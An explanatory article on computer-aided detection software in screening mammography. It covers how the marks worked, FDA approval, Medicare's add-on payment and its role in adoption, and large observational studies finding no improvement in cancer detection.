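# Computer-aided detection in screening mammography as a precedent for assistive diagnostic software

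## What the software did and what the radiologist was meant to do

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image for a radiologist to consider. It was first widely used in screening mammography, the routine X-raying of women who have no symptoms of breast cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998, and competing products followed. American radiologists came to read most screening mammograms with CAD. Large studies of routine practice then found no gain in accuracy, and researchers have argued since about why, and about how much of this history applies to newer software. The argument depends on a few measures of accuracy and on how radiologists were meant to use the marks.

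### Reading a screening mammogram

A technologist compresses each breast and takes two X-rays, one from above and one at an angle, so a standard set has four images. Radiologists search the images mainly for calcifications and masses. Calcifications are tiny deposits of calcium that show up as bright specks, and a tight cluster of them can be an early sign of cancer. Masses are dense patches, which are more suspicious when lines radiate from them. Normal breast tissue is also bright, varies widely from woman to woman, and overlaps in a flat image, so it can hide a cancer or look like one.

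Very few screened women have cancer. *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition from screen-film to digital* reports that the Dutch national programme found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 screens in 7.3 million screens between 2004 and 2011. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports 5.07 per 1,000 among 22,673 women. At that rate, a radiologist reads about 200 mammograms for every cancer found.

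In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each one. In one group of 22,673 women whose mammograms were double-read, every mammogram on which either radiologist noticed an abnormality went to a consensus conference. The conferences reviewed 6.3% of the mammograms, and 3.1% of the women were then recalled for further tests. The second reader is there to catch what the first one misses. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) report in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that a single reader can miss 16% to 31% of detectable cancers. CAD offered a second look without a second radiologist. In its 2002 summary of the evidence on a competing product, the MammoReader, the FDA said that clinics could use the device as an alternative to double reading. The software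 consultancy Innolitics reprints that summary as *SECOND LOOK (P010038)*.

### The measures, on 1,000 invented women

Take 1,000 women, six of whom have breast cancer. The numbers are made up, but they are of a realistic size for American practice.

| | Radiologist recalls her | Radiologist does not recall her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Does not have cancer | 95 | 899 | 994 |
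| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the radiologist calls back for further tests: 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist reads as positive: 5 ÷ 6 = 83%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist reads as negative: 899 ÷ 994 = 90.4%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive readings that prove to be cancer: 5 ÷ 100 = 5%.
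- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, here 5.
- The sixth woman's cancer is an interval cancer if it comes to light after her negative screen and before her next one is due. The interval cancer rate is then 1 per 1,000.

Some of the cancers in such counts are ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may or may not become invasive cancer. In the Dutch programme, DCIS made up 0.94 of the 5.7 cancers per 1,000. If one of the five detected cancers in the table is DCIS, the detection rate for invasive cancer is 4 per 1,000. A tool that finds more DCIS therefore raises the detection rate and the sensitivity, whether or not it prevents any dangerous tumours.

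Researchers learn that the sixth woman has cancer only by waiting after the screen, usually for a year, as *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program* notes. If they wait longer, they find more interval cancers, which lowers the calculated sensitivity. With two years between screens, the Dutch programme had 2.2 interval cancers per 1,000 and a sensitivity of 71.4%. It also recalled only 17.8 women per 1,000, less than a fifth of the number in the invented table, so figures from different countries are hard to compare.

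Because cancer is rare, a study also needs a very large number of women to measure a change in sensitivity with any confidence, but far fewer to measure a change in specificity or recall. In the table, one more cancer found or missed moves sensitivity by 17 percentage points, while ten more false alarms move specificity by one point.

### From film to marks

The FDA (1998) estimated that American screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. About half of the missed cancers had visible signs that the radiologist had overlooked, and the other half had visible signs that looked benign. CAD was for the overlooked cancers. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database lists ImageChecker's purpose as "minimizing observational oversights", and the manufacturer later compared the device to a spellchecker.

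The early products worked on film. A laser scanner turned each developed film into a digital image, which a computer then searched. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) describes the design that most systems shared. The program separated a candidate spot from its background, measured features of the spot, and used the measurements to classify it. Engineers chose most of those features by hand, based on what radiologists already knew about how cancers look.

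Hologic's manual *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008) describes in detail a later version of the product, which took digital mammograms directly. To find calcifications, the program first used a trained neural network to pick out bright specks, so it was not entirely hand-designed. A cluster normally counted only if it had three or more specks, each at least 150 microns across and within 3 millimetres of another. A further filter then weighed more than a dozen features of the cluster, including contrast, shape and size. For masses, the program assessed the density, shape and margin of dense regions and measured how many pixels lay on lines pointing to a common centre.

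The program next compared the four images to check whether a finding appeared in both views of the same breast and whether the left and right breasts differed. It ranked the remaining candidates by comparing them with a database of known cases and kept those above a fixed threshold, up to a limit of eight calcification marks and four mass marks for a standard set. The radiologist saw a triangle over a suspected calcification cluster, an asterisk over a suspected mass, and a pointed cross where the two coincided.

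The program left out much of what a radiologist considers. It did not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, and it was not designed to detect thickened skin or a retracted nipple. It was less sensitive in dense tissue, where radiologists also struggle, and for masses wider than 2.5 centimetres. It sometimes marked harmless features, such as calcified arteries, lymph nodes and places where strands of normal tissue crossed.

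When the MammoReader's makers repeatedly scanned the films from the same 60 cancer cases, the marks varied because of the scanner, not the software. On average, 5.6% of the cancer sites marked after the original scan lost their mark after a repeat scan, and about as many unmarked sites gained one.

### How often the marks were right

On cancers that doctors had already diagnosed, the marks were usually in the right place. The MammoReader's makers ran it on 465 cancer cases and it marked at least one cancer in 89.3% of them. On 265 cases without cancer it left an average of 3.32 false marks each. Hologic published figures for each of the three threshold settings of ImageChecker 9.1, measured on its own test collection of 1,355 cancer cases and 445 normal ones:

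| Threshold setting | Calcification cases marked | Mass cases marked | All cancer cases marked | False marks per normal case | Normal cases with no mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest marks | 95% | 83% | 88% | 1.0 | 48.3% |
| Middle | 96% | 88% | 91% | 1.5 | 35.1% |
| Most sensitive | 97% | 90% | 93% | 2.0 | 24.5% |

Calcifications are easier for the software to detect than masses because they stand out sharply from their background and vary less in appearance. This difference appears in nearly every test of these products.

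Independent researchers got similar results on similar cancers. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), Gilbert, Astley and colleagues ran ImageChecker 5.0 on British screening films from 1996, at a setting that gave about 2.5 false marks per case. The software correctly marked 94% of the 85 cancers that the two original readers had found, and left at least one mark on 64% of the normal mammograms.

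Radiologists had found those 85 cancers without help, but a second reader is useful for the cancers they miss. In the British sample, the software had marked the right spot on 17% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed only later. Many of these were probably not visible in 1996, so they are a harsh test. Interval cancers are a somewhat fairer test. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports correct marks on the earlier, negative films in 16 of 31 of these cases, at 2.8 marks per case. Results were better when researchers began with cancers that were visible in hindsight. Muralidhar and colleagues cite a study by Birdwell and Ikeda of 115 cancers that radiologists had missed, in which an early ImageChecker marked 30 of 35 calcifications and 58 of 80 masses.

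The company behind MammoReader gave the FDA the same kind of estimate, and the case for approval rested on that estimate. The company collected 327 consecutive cancers in women who had an earlier mammogram that a radiologist had read as negative. For each case, three radiologists looked at both sets of films, with the reports, and judged whether the cancer was already visible on the earlier set and would have warranted a recall if something had drawn attention to it. Weighting each case by the share of the three who said yes gave 109 such cancers, a third of the total. The software had marked 75 of them. From this the company concluded that 23% of the women could have had their cancers found an average of 14 months earlier.

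The FDA accepted the study but warned, in the summary that Innolitics reprints, that the figure might be too high because the judges knew they were looking at cancer. This is a serious weakness, because a radiologist in a clinic has to find the correct marks among many false ones. At 3.32 false marks per healthy woman, the 994 women without cancer in the invented table would have about 3,300 false marks. The six women with cancer would have about nine correct ones, at the MammoReader's rate of 1.53 per cancer case. At ImageChecker 9.1's middle setting, there would still be about 1,500 false marks. Software with this many false marks can help only if the radiologist can pick out the few correct ones. In a community practice studied by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists rejected 97.4% of all marks, according to Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009) in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

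The MammoReader software also did best on the cancers that a careful second human reader would likely have spotted. It marked 74% of the cancers that all three judges would have recalled, but only 46% of those that just one would have.

### The second-reader protocol

The manufacturers and the FDA based the instructions for use on these strengths and weaknesses. The sequence below combines the FDA's description and the ImageChecker manual.

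1. The radiologist reads the original images without the software and reaches a decision. In the British study the readers wrote down any abnormality on a form before they could see a mark.
2. Only then does the radiologist switch on the marks. On the film systems they appeared on a monitor, over a reduced copy of the images.
3. The radiologist goes back to each marked place on the original images. The marked copy is a map, too coarse for diagnosis.
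4. For each mark, the radiologist decides whether the place needs further tests or whether to dismiss it.
5. The radiologist recalls every woman whom the unaided reading had already singled out, together with any woman added after looking at the marks.

Nover and colleagues describe two of the FDA's conditions that this arrangement depends on. Radiologists must interpret the mammogram before they see the marks, and they must not disregard a finding because the software did not mark it. Hologic included the second condition in its warnings, telling users not to be "dissuaded from working up a finding" because it has no mark. This condition is needed because, on the figures above, the software misses around one mass in eight among diagnosed cancers and perhaps half of the interval cancers, so the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a spot is healthy.

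The protocol takes extra time and practice. Tchou and colleagues, as summarised by Masud and colleagues, found that looking at the marks added 23 seconds (19%) to the average reading. Gilbert's team trained their readers for two months on practice sets in which the share of cancers fell in steps from 25% to 5%, to teach them to dismiss marks in a population where nearly every mark is false.

Under the protocol, marks may add recalls but never cancel them, so sensitivity and the recall rate cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. The FDA accepted this in advance, noting that the MammoReader "necessarily increased" the callback rate. In the makers' test, ten radiologists each read 150 mammograms with the software and 150 without. The recall rate was 18.1% with it and 15.1% without, a difference of 45 recalls in 1,500 readings. The radiologists could note which recalls the marks had prompted,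 and they named only nine. The notes were optional, so some prompted recalls may have gone unrecorded, and part of the difference may be chance.

The usefulness of the marks depends on whether the additional women recalled have cancer. Suppose the marks lead the radiologist in the invented table to recall 20 more women. If one of them is the woman with the missed cancer, sensitivity rises from 83% to 100%, specificity falls to 88.5%, and the positive predictive value stays at 5%. If none of them has cancer, sensitivity stays at 83%, specificity falls to 88.4%, and the positive predictive value falls to 4.2%. The recall rate is 12% in both cases, but the device is useful in the first and useless in the second because of one woman in 1,000.

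All of this assumes that radiologists follow the steps. If they skip the unaided reading, or dismiss a finding because the software did not mark it, sensitivity can also fall.

### The assistive level and the dispute over CAD

Several scales rank medical software by how much it decides without a clinician. At the lowest level, called assistive, the software points something out and the clinician decides. Mammography CAD is the standard example because its legal definition closely matches that description. Under the American device rule, quoted in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, such a product directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image. It does not replace a qualified radiologist's review, sort patients by urgency or recommend a diagnosis. Mammography CAD also has a long record of use in ordinary clinics, with studies that followed women to see who turned out to have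 cancer. Few other assistive products have such a record, so people often return to this one when they want to know whether a clinician's review makes imperfect software safe and useful.

Some writers argue that computer-aided detection (CAD) failed even though a radiologist had the final say on every image. They say radiologists who saw the software's marks recalled more healthy women and found no more cancer. Others argue that CAD helped a little and that researchers judged it wrongly. Muralidhar and colleagues took this view in 2008, repeating critics' objections that radiologists in the best-known negative study, by Joshua Fenton's team, had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms and might not yet have got used to it.

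The remaining view is that the early products were one weak technology and are a poor guide to newer AI, which learns its features from large collections of images. Data on false marks give this view some support. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* reports that an older CAD product put false marks on 83% of 242 cancer-free mammograms, while an AI-based one put them on 52% of the same mammograms. The test set contained only three cancers, and both programs marked all three, so the comparison cannot show which program finds more cancers.

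## How the software spread once Medicare paid for it

R2 Technology applied for FDA approval of ImageChecker on 16 December 1997. The agency's outside panel of radiology experts endorsed the device unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, and the FDA approved it on 26 June 1998. American clinics were slow to buy it at first, and most of the growth came after Congress told Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, to pay extra for mammograms read with CAD.

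### The evidence behind the approval

When the FDA announced the approval, it said ImageChecker raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The agency relied on the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. Two years later, *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) reported similar retrospective evidence, which suggests where the figure of 88 came from.

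Burhenne's team gathered 1,083 screening mammograms that had led to a cancer diagnosis at 13 facilities. For 427 of these cancers, the team had the woman's previous mammogram. In hindsight, the cancer was visible on 286 of those earlier films (67%). Panels of radiologists reviewed the earlier films blind and judged that 115 of the 427 (27%) warranted a recall. The software had correctly marked 89 of the 115 (77%). The team concluded that the original radiologists had caught 427 of 542 cancers, a sensitivity of 79%, and that CAD could have prevented up to 77% of the misses.

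The FDA estimated that radiologists overlook about ten of every 100 cancers. If the software marks 77% of those ten and the radiologist acts on every correct mark, the number found rises from 80 to 87.7. The FDA did not explain its figure of "almost 88" in the announcement, but it fits this calculation. If the agency reached it this way, the figure describes what radiologists could have found with perfect use of the marks, not what they did find.

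The same study measured the recall rates of 14 radiologists before and after their clinics installed the software. The rate fell from 8.3% to 7.6%, so the team reported no significant increase. Under the second-reader protocol, marks can only add recalls, so the fall must have had another cause, such as chance or a change in which women came for screening. Recall rates also don't measure whether the marks led anyone to a cancer.

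Some radiologists were sceptical from the start. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) gave the list price as $179,500 and quoted Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco. He called the product "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist", and asked whether his colleagues would pay that much plus the running costs. R2 had been selling the system in Europe since spring 1997 and had placed about six units.

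### How Congress came to pay for it

Medicare's own agency usually decides what the programme pays for, but the makers of mammography equipment went to Congress instead. The Center for Public Integrity's *Unproven for older women, digital mammography saps Medicare dollars* describes their campaign, which was mainly about digital mammography, where direct digital images replace film. E. Clay Shaw, a Republican congressman from Florida, took up the cause after General Electric showed him a film mammogram next to a digital one. In September 2000 he introduced a bill that would have paid $155 for a digital screening mammogram, when Medicare's limit for a screening mammogram was about to become $69.23.

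General Electric also had a financial interest in CAD. In April 1998 it agreed to package ImageChecker with its planned digital machines, and a month later it was the main investor when R2 raised $11 million.

The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, opposed the bill. Its chairman, Harvey Neiman, wrote to Congress that the provision might be seen as a sign that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study", decided what was medically appropriate (Diagnostic Imaging, *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR*). The Susan G. Komen foundation, a breast cancer charity, supported the higher payment. Shaw's bill stalled, but Congress put a version of it into a large spending law. The same section of that law provided an extra payment for computer analysis of film mammograms.

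Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, who later led several studies of CAD, attributes Congress's agreement partly to lobbying by manufacturers, who saw Medicare coverage as critical to early sales. In his team's account, which Health Imaging's *AIM* summarised in 2010, members of Congress also knew that women ranked breast cancer high among their health worries and did not want to seem to be denying them an advance. Congress had abolished its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to ask about the evidence. Medicare's administrators could not easily correct this through the price. Their spokeswoman told the Center for Public Integrity that the programme pays according to the resources a test uses, without any clinical assessment of whether it works.

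### When payment began, and how much it was

The Health Care Financing Administration, which later became the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), ordered Medicare payment for the software to begin on 1 April 2001. The order appears in *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), a memorandum to the contractors that processed Medicare claims. Among later accounts, AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* also gives 2001, but *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* incorrectly gives 2002.

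For the rest of that year, Medicare added $15 to the $69.23 limit when a clinic converted a film to a digital image and a computer analysed it for abnormalities. Clinics received less than the new limit of $84.23 if they charged less or if the local rate for a diagnostic mammogram was lower.

CMS told its contractors that from 1 January 2002 CAD would have its own add-on billing codes and Medicare would pay for mammography under its ordinary physician fee schedule. Writers who date the start of payment to 2002 probably have this change in mind. The payment also went up. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) printed the 2002 rate as $17.14, which is almost certainly a misprint for $17.74. The two components it listed add up to $17.74, and only that figure gives the 7.8% rise it reported for the following year.

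| Period | Extra payment per examination | For equipment and staff | For the radiologist's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2001 | $15.00 | $10.20 | $4.80 |
| 2002 | $17.74 | $14.48 | $3.26 |
| From March 2003 | $19.13 | $15.82 | $3.31 |

Medicare's fee for computer-aided detection (CAD) later fell. The marketing director of iCAD, a CAD manufacturer, put the national Medicare average at $12 in MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). By 2015 Medicare paid about $7 and many private insurers paid more than $20, according to a study by Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues.

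### Counting the users

The adoption figures do not all count the same thing. Most come from Fenton's team, who looked for CAD billing codes in Medicare claims. Their 2010 study linked the claims to cancer registries and covered women aged 68 to 89. Two later studies, which AuntMinnie and The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis* summarised, extended the count to 2006 and 2009. Figures for later years come from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries, and from an editorial by Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee that UCLA Health summarised.

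| Year | Share with CAD | What the figure counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.5% to 4.8% | Screening mammograms of women on Medicare, in three analyses | Health Imaging, AuntMinnie, The ASCO Post |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Screening mammograms of women on Medicare aged 68 to 89 | Health Imaging |
| 2006 | 60.5% | Screening mammograms of women on Medicare | AuntMinnie |
| 2008 | 74% | Mammograms, probably Medicare's | *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* |
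| 2009 | 79.7% | Screening mammograms of women on Medicare | The ASCO Post |
| 2012 | 83% | Mammograms in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium | Wellman and colleagues |
| 2016 | over 92% | Imaging facilities, whatever share of their mammograms they read with CAD | UCLA Health |

AuntMinnie's *Study* (2014) reported that, in a Yale University study, CAD use among women on Medicare rose from 3.2% in 2001–2002 to 33.1% in 2008–2009. The later figure is lower than that of Fenton's team, apparently because the Yale team divided by all the women in its sample, and only 42.6% of the later group had a screening mammogram. Among the women who were screened, the share comes to about 78%, close to what Fenton's team found.

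The early figures are less certain than the late ones. When Fenton and colleagues tested the accuracy of Medicare claims, the claims correctly identified 96.6% of mammograms read with CAD but only 86.7% of those read without it, wrongly showing CAD for the other 13%. That error rate must have been lower in 2001, when claims showed CAD on less than 5% of all mammograms. But if the 13% rate applied in 2003, the true share of mammograms read with CAD that year was closer to 16% than to the 27% shown in claims. The same correction leaves the 2009 figure at about 80%, because few mammograms were still read without CAD by then. Clinics may therefore have adopted CAD more slowly at first than the published figures suggest, and then faster.

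### Whether the payment caused the spread

Fenton's team suggested in 2010 that Medicare coverage can lead to the rapid spread of a preventive technology. The timing fits, since few clinics used CAD in the first two years after its approval and use rose at least threefold between 2001 and 2003, even after the correction above. But the study was observational and covered only three years, all after Congress had passed the law, so it had no earlier trend for comparison. Nafziger (2010) pointed out in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* that greater awareness of CAD or better evidence for it could have produced the same rise. The Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council also cautioned in *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) that Medicare coverage of a new technology does not guarantee its adoption.

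Clinics had a fairly strong financial incentive to buy the software. Fenton told Nafziger that a clinic could recover the cost of its equipment after about 5,000 mammograms and that everything after that was "money in the bank". At $19.13 each, 5,000 mammograms bring in about $96,000, which is close to his team's estimate of $100,000 or more for an installation. iCAD's marketing director disputed both numbers in 2010, saying that an average system cost $50,000 or less and that a $12 fee was no great incentive. By her own figures, the fee would still cover the system after about 4,200 mammograms. Neither calculation includes running costs, and a clinic that had paid R2's 1998 list price would have needed more than 9,000 mammograms to recover it.

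The argument is weaker for radiologists. Nafziger doubted that they gained, because staff had to feed each film into a scanner and radiologists had to spend time on the marks. Medicare's fees support his doubt. In the timing study described earlier, the marks added 23 seconds to a reading of roughly two minutes. Medicare paid the radiologist about $22 for an ordinary screening reading in 2001 and $3.31 for the CAD part in 2003, which is about a fifth less per second for looking at marks than for reading the mammogram. The owner of the equipment, who was sometimes the radiologist, had more reason to want CAD.

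Digital mammography cannot explain CAD's early growth. According to the Center for Public Integrity, digital examinations made up about 4% of Medicare's mammography claims in 2003 and 10% in 2005. CAD was used on 27% of screening mammograms in 2003 and 60.5% in 2006, so most clinics with CAD must have been using it on film. Digital machines probably helped later, because they removed the need to scan film and accounted for 53% of claims by 2008. CMS had allowed payment for CAD alongside digital mammograms in October 2002, and its *Mammography Computer Aided Detection (CAD) Equipment* (2003) confirmed that computer analysis of direct digital images also counted as CAD. Nafziger's report that Medicare paid for CAD only on film in 2003 therefore appears to be wrong.

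The effect of marketing is harder to separate from the effect of payment. Fenton told MD+DI that reimbursement was a central part of the manufacturers' marketing, so salespeople may have persuaded clinics to buy the system by pointing to the fee. A second manufacturer entered the American market in 2002, in the middle of the rise in use, and its sales effort could have increased use regardless of the fee.

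Another explanation is that there were too few radiologists to read every mammogram twice. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, low fees for reading mammograms had caused a shortage of skilled readers, and CMS responded by paying more for readings with CAD. The shortage may well have made radiologists receptive to a cheaper second reader. But Congress, not CMS, created the payment, after manufacturers had lobbied for it. CAD also lengthens each reading, so it doesn't help a clinic that struggles to get its mammograms read once.

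Fear of lawsuits is also a plausible reason for adoption, but there is little evidence to test this. By 2010, iCAD's marketing director was saying that clinicians saw CAD as a "standard of care". If most clinics use a device, a radiologist who misses a cancer without it may have to explain why they didn't use it. That pressure grows as more clinics use the device, so it could explain late adoption of CAD better than early adoption.

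Use of CAD kept rising while Medicare's fee fell from $19 to about $7. The fee seems to have mattered mostly when a clinic was deciding whether to buy the system, since otherwise a cut of more than half should have slowed or reversed the growth. After the purchase, each reading cost little, and private insurers often paid more than Medicare did. Payment was therefore probably an important cause of the early spread but a much weaker influence on whether clinics kept using CAD.

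### What it cost, and the end of the fee

Fenton's team put Medicare's CAD fees at about $19.5 million for 2003, or roughly a million examinations at $19.13 each. According to The ASCO Post's summary, their later study put CAD's total cost to Medicare from 2001 to 2009 at about $279 million, made up of $163 million in fees, $54 million for follow-up tests and procedures, and $62 million for treating DCIS that the team attributed to CAD. The fees are payments that Medicare made, but the other two amounts depend on how many extra tests and diagnoses CAD caused, which is in dispute. The team estimated that using CAD on every Medicare screening mammogram would have cost over $67 million a year, or about 7% of what Medicare spent on mammography screening.

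The most widely repeated estimate of spending on computer-aided detection is more than $400 million a year, from the 2015 study by Lehman, Wellman and colleagues. It covers the whole country, not just Medicare. That amount would pay for 20 million examinations at $20 each, or 57 million at Medicare's $7. The total therefore depends heavily on what private insurers paid, which varied and is harder to check than Medicare's prices. The estimate is plausibly about the right size, but it is less reliable than Fenton's count of Medicare fees.

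Whether CAD was good value depends on how many extra cancers it found. In a 2010 editorial summarised by Health Imaging, Karla Kerlikowske used pooled results from earlier studies to estimate that CAD led to 50 more cancer diagnoses and 1,190 more false alarms for every 100,000 women screened. At the 2003 rate, the CAD fees for those women would come to about $1.9 million, or some $38,000 for each extra cancer, not counting follow-up tests. The largest studies of routine practice concluded that CAD found no extra cancers, in which case the fees paid for no improvement in detection.

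Kerlikowske asked doctors to demand more evidence than FDA approval before adopting such tools. Cary Gross, who led the Yale study, told AuntMinnie in 2014 that Medicare could not realistically stop paying for technologies already in wide use, because he estimated that some 90% of what it covers lacks adequate evidence about patients' outcomes. He preferred that Medicare pay for newer technologies only if clinics collected data on them. A year later Fenton, in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, argued that Congress, which had created the payment for CAD, should withdraw it. His commentary appeared alongside Lehman's study. At the time, Imaging Technology News' *Editorial responds to study finding computed-aided detection did not improve* (2015) described CAD as a tool used on nearly all mammograms.

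Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2018, according to Elmore and Lee's editorial. It is unclear whether use then fell. The editorial's adoption figure is from 2016. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, a 2021 review, still describes most American screening mammograms as read with CAD, but the large study it then discusses covers 2003 to 2009. Use also became harder to measure, because Fenton's team had counted CAD by its billing codes and clinics now have little reason to bill for it. Clinics had already bought the software and had kept using it as the fee dropped to $7, so losing the rest of the fee gave them little reason to stop using it, and any fall was probably gradual.

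## The case that it did not help, from studies of routine screening

The manufacturers had tested CAD on chosen sets of films. To learn how it performed in clinics, researchers had to follow women through ordinary screening and see who turned out to have cancer. Four large American studies published between 2007 and 2015 did this, and they are the main evidence that CAD did not help. Joshua Fenton's team carried out the first three, and Constance Lehman, a radiologist then at the University of Washington, led the fourth. None of the four clearly showed that radiologists found more invasive cancer with CAD. Women screened with CAD also had more false alarms or more follow-up tests in the first three studies, but not in Lehman's.

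All four studies are observational. Each compared clinics, periods or radiologists with and without CAD, and adjusted for the differences between them. Most criticism of the studies is about whether they adjusted well enough.

### Seven clinics that adopted CAD

Fenton's team published its first study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. It used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of mammography registries, for 43 facilities in Washington State, Colorado and New Hampshire from 1998 to 2002. The records covered 429,345 screening mammograms of more than 222,000 women. According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, 2,351 of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

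Seven of the 43 facilities began using CAD during those years, and all seven bought ImageChecker. Six used it for every screening mammogram and the seventh for about 80%. The team could therefore compare the seven facilities before and after they adopted the software, and compare both periods with the 36 facilities that never had it.

| | 36 facilities that never used CAD | Seven adopters before CAD | Seven adopters with CAD |
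|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
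| DCIS found per 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

At the seven facilities that adopted computer-aided detection, specificity fell by three percentage points, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Radiologists found almost exactly the same number of cancers as before, but the share that were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rose from 28% to 37%.

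Sensitivity did rise, from 80.4% to 84.0%. But only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD, so the gain amounts to about six cancers, a difference that chance could easily produce. The team estimated that a proper test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, whereas this study had 31,186 read with CAD.

A drift back towards the average would explain only part of the rise in false alarms at the seven adopters. Clinics that recall unusually few women tend to drift back in this way, with or without new software, and the adopters did start with a lower recall rate than the 36 other facilities, at 10.1% against 11.2%. But drift alone should have taken their rate only to somewhere near 11%, and it rose to 13.2%.

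Fenton's team then adjusted for the women's age, breast density and time since their last mammogram, for the radiologists' experience, and for several features of the facilities. They reported odds ratios. For specificity, the odds are the share of healthy women whom radiologists clear, divided by the share whom they recall. The odds ratio is the odds with CAD divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference and less than 1 means CAD did worse. The ratio for specificity was 0.68, which would lower the adopters' specificity from 90.2% to about 86%, a slightly larger fall than in the unadjusted figures. The ratio for sensitivity was 1.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 2.63, a range that includes both a moderate loss and a large gain.

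The team also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a single measure of accuracy. It estimates how often radiologists would rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The area was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, which is the basis for the claim that CAD made radiologists less accurate.

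Another widely quoted estimate from the study is that radiologists would recall 157 more women, and biopsy 15 more, for each additional cancer that CAD helped them find. This estimate seems to rely on the rise in sensitivity, which may have been due to chance. The raw rates give a much worse ratio, with 31 more recalls and 0.05 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about 600 recalls for each extra cancer. Neither figure is reliable because there were so few cancers in the CAD group.

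Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the study "the most comprehensive analysis of computer-aided detection in breast screening to date". He found the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*.

CAD's supporters objected strongly. *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, a later report by Yee, an AuntMinnie editor, describes their main points. Besides the small share of mammograms read with CAD, these were that only seven of the 43 centres had used it and that different radiologists had read the mammograms with and without it. The seven centres did differ from the rest. About 72% of their mammograms before CAD came from women who had had another one in the previous 9 to 20 months, against 49% elsewhere, and their radiologists had fewer years of experience. The team adjusted for these differences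 but could not adjust for unmeasured ones, such as a change of management or a lawsuit that made a clinic more cautious.

The objection that radiologists had not yet got used to the software is weaker. The adopters used CAD for an average of 18 months within the study, and when the team excluded each facility's first three months with it, the odds ratio for specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.62. The team also found no change in CAD's effect over time. If radiologists were learning to handle the marks, they were taking longer than a year or two.

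### A larger sample of film mammograms

Fenton told Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, that his team's first study took place during the early adoption of CAD, included few facilities, and did not examine the size or stage of the cancers. The team tried to correct these limitations in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011). The study used records from the same consortium for more than 1.6 million film mammograms of 684,956 women, taken at 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006.

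MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that 25 of the 90 facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. That is about 700 months of use in total, over five times as many as in the first study. The two studies are not independent. The second covers seven states, including all three from the first, and the years overlap, so it probably includes many of the same mammograms.

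False positives rose again with CAD, but by less than in the earlier study. At facilities that installed it, the false-positive rate typically went from 8% to 9%. The adjusted odds ratio for specificity was 0.87, compared with 0.68 earlier, and was still statistically significant. The share of positive readings that proved to be cancer fell from 4.3% to 3.6% at the facilities with CAD and held steady at the others, according to Health Imaging's report on the *JNCI* study.

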